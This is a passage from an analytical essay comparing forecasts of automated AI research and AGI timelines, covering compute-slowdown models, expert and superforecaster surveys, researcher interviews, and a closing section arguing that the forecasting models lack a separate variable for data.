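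Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published nine months after the note, allows a rough check. With the middle values, Kwa's equations imply that by October 2026 AI speeds up software progress by a factor of about 1.2. With all the relevant values at the fast end of his ranges, the factor is 1.7. METR's findings imply that AI had sped up Anthropic's overall progress, which includes more than software, by a factor of about 1.7. The model was therefore probably too cautious about automation, at least for Anthropic, although the low end of METR's range, about 1.2, would fit the model's middle estimate much better.

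### How far a slowdown in compute would delay progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume nearly the opposite about researchers. In their model, only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. Adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference, so a software intelligence explosion is impossible by assumption.

Time horizons depend on effective compute, which grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Because better algorithms also come from compute in this model, everything follows one input:

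growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

The constant c comes from OpenAI's 2018–2025 record, when compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. If the growth rate of compute halves, time horizons take twice as long to double.

This works only if a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, two families whose members differ mainly in size. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope fitted both families well, but the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

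They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under those projections, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. It would reach an 80% success rate on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests.

The slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and a milestone eight doublings away arrives almost five years late. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results is real, even the milestone of one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

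A slowdown of this kind is plausible because larger investments take longer to pay off. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer spending $30 million to $1 billion on chips waits about half a year for them. A $10 billion to $30 billion data centre or power plant takes two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory, which costs about $300 billion, takes four to five. If spending tripled every year, investors committing to a factory four years ahead would have to plan for 81 times current demand.

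If the model includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6x a year. But this version of the model doesn't include AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster.

Recent progress doesn't fit the model well. Whitfill and colleagues started from a seven-month doubling time. With the more recent doubling time of four months, the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in about May 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The model also leaves out research labour, so it can't represent AI doing more of the work, which METR considers the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. The forecast is most useful as a slow scenario in which chips, rather than researchers, limit progress.

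### What forecasters and researchers believe about the assumptions

Most surveys ask for dates, which reveal little about why people disagree. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, asked about acceleration itself in a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much within some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

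That is a demanding threshold. If effective compute normally grows 15x a year, as in the earlier example, it grows about 11 million-fold in six years. The same growth in two years would require about 3,400x a year. If training compute still grew 5x a year, efficiency would have to grow about 675x a year.

The conditional forecasts help explain the source of the disagreement. When asked to assume that AI systems outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median probability of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%. So the two groups largely agreed about what such an achievement would mean, and both still thought the acceleration unlikely. The experts put its probability above 50% only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters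 doubted it even then.

The typical expert therefore saw a large difference between completing research projects and replacing researchers. Both groups expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements after initial training, not from faster growth in physical compute. These medians are suggestive at best, because there were only 18 participants and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also found signs that participants had interpreted the question in different ways.

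*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives more detail about those doubts, based on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Eleven interviewees worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers asked them how AI would change the rate of AI progress, and whether they expected an intelligence explosion or doubted parts of the idea.

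Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell which ones were good.

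These counts reflect only what came to mind for the researchers, so they don't measure how many consider data a serious limit. One researcher at a leading company who mentioned data saw no other likely limit and said data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". This view is close to the argument that models can learn only as much as their checks and sources provide.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail, and sceptics pointed out that companies benefit from impressing investors. Some participants also said that people who strongly believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for those companies. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, because Field and colleagues didn't choose participants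 at random. They invited 182 people, chosen partly for their work on self-improving AI, so participants probably take the idea more seriously than the field as a whole.

Experts were similarly divided at a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University policy research centre. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that they disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research was to lead to rapid acceleration, but considered it a potential source of major strategic surprise.

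### The expert panel's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, enough time for considered answers but not for detailed modelling.

The headline question in the April and May 2026 survey, published that June, was when more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

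The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' median estimates gives a rough unconditional chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so AGI becomes more likely than not around 2057.

Clark forecasts a different event, giving a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Such a system might still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher at their jobs, so this forecast and the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 could both be right. But if they are, then in at least two thirds of the cases where AI can build its successor by 2028, AGI still doesn't exist eleven years later. That would require automated research to stall, or its gains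 to stay mostly within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities allows for this, but someone who expects a fast takeoff would find it very hard to accept.

The panel also made forecasts that can be checked much sooner, and its medians were too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment that 33% was five problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks, but it still met the 2030 forecast years early.

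In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours to eight hours in less than six months.

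These errors are a good reason to move the panel's benchmark dates earlier. They are a weaker reason to move the 2050 date earlier by the same proportion, because experts who underestimated test scores may still be right that the scores are a poor guide to performance in every occupation.

### The forecasts side by side

The table compares the assumptions behind the main forecasts. "Absent" means a model has no variable for that factor, and "unstated" means people gave a date or probability without stating their assumptions. The first row comes from AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), in which Lifland's median from extending time horizons is 2027, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2039.

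| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability | Data | Automation | r | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 (Lifland, time horizons) | Superhuman coder | 2027 | Absent | Speeds up research before the milestone | Absent | Keeps growing |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 (Lifland's values) | Automated coder | Late 2030 | Absent; keeps pace with algorithms | Coding first, then research taste | About 0.8 from taste alone | Growth slows; limits experiments |
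| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Absent | Fast, based largely on Anthropic's figures | 0.9 to 1.2 from taste alone (August values) | Limits experiments |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | Mid-to-late 2032 | Absent | Never quite complete | About 0.3 for labour | Growth slows after 2029 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | One-month tasks, 50% success | 2033 | Absent | No effect | 0 for labour | Growth slows after about 2028 |
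| METR pilot, 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | Before 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can build its successor unaided | 60% by end of 2028 | Unstated | Complete | Unstated | Unstated |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AGI, as judged by the panel | 2050, if before 2100 | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

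Much of the spread among the models comes from their different milestones. In Kwa's equations, each tenfold reduction in the work left for people takes about 2.6 more years at the starting pace. Moving the milestone from 99% automation to 90% would therefore bring the date forward by about as much as changing many of the disputed assumptions would. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ran into this problem when it compared well-known forecasters' dates under a single definition of AGI, and it acknowledged that the definition was a bit of a stretch for some of them.

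The effect of assumptions is easier to see in forecasts of the same milestone, because differences in definition can't explain the disagreement. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and definition, but their medians for an automated coder were 26 months apart. For an eight-hour horizon at 80% success, the panel's medians ranged from 2028 among superforecasters to 2037 among the public.

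The whole spread can't be divided neatly between the two causes, because the time between milestones is itself an assumption about takeoff. Changing the milestone may move the date by only months for the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who expect a fast takeoff, but it could move the date by decades for someone who expects experiments, data or factories to hold AI back.

Differences in milestones and conditions can explain most of the range from 2027 to 2033 in the modelled forecasts, but they can't plausibly explain the gap between 2027 and 2050 unless takeoff is slow. Some of that gap may reflect expectations about politics, because the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development and the panel's question doesn't.

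### What the missing data variable hides

None of the five modelled forecasts in the table has a separate variable for data. Like the AI Futures Model, the others include past gains from data in the trend they extend, so they in effect assume that those gains will continue.

Kwa's model can show how much this might matter. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributed two-thirds of efficiency gains to better text. The table applies that share to Kwa's starting rate of 5x a year and keeps everything else at its starting pace, so the dates are useful only for comparison with each other.

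| Gains from data | Efficiency growth per year | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | 1.7x | Late 2035 |
| Fall by half | 2.9x | Early 2033 |
| Continue | 5x | Autumn 2031 |
| Double | 15x | Early 2030 |

The range is almost six years, about as wide as the spread between the modelled forecasts. The extremes are unlikely, and the two-thirds share may not hold for large models or for training done after a model has learned from text. But even halving the gains delays the milestone by a year and a half, a longer delay than removing AI's help with research causes in the full model.

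Cunningham and colleagues come closer to including data. In one version of their model, data is an input to AI capability, and a shortage can weaken the feedback loop. The version with economic feedback assumes that a 1% rise in output increases the rate at which data accumulates by 1%, as it does for chips. This is reasonable for data that money can buy, such as expert-written tasks, but doubtful where the shortage is of reliable ways to check answers, since spending more doesn't necessarily produce them. The condition they calibrate, which gives the 15% threshold, has no separate term for data.

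A forecasting model would need more than one data variable, because data for different kinds of work may run out at different times. Data for coding could grow with compute, while data for judging long research projects might grow only as fast as people can finish those projects. A model that treated the two separately could predict an automated coder soon and a superhuman AI researcher much later.
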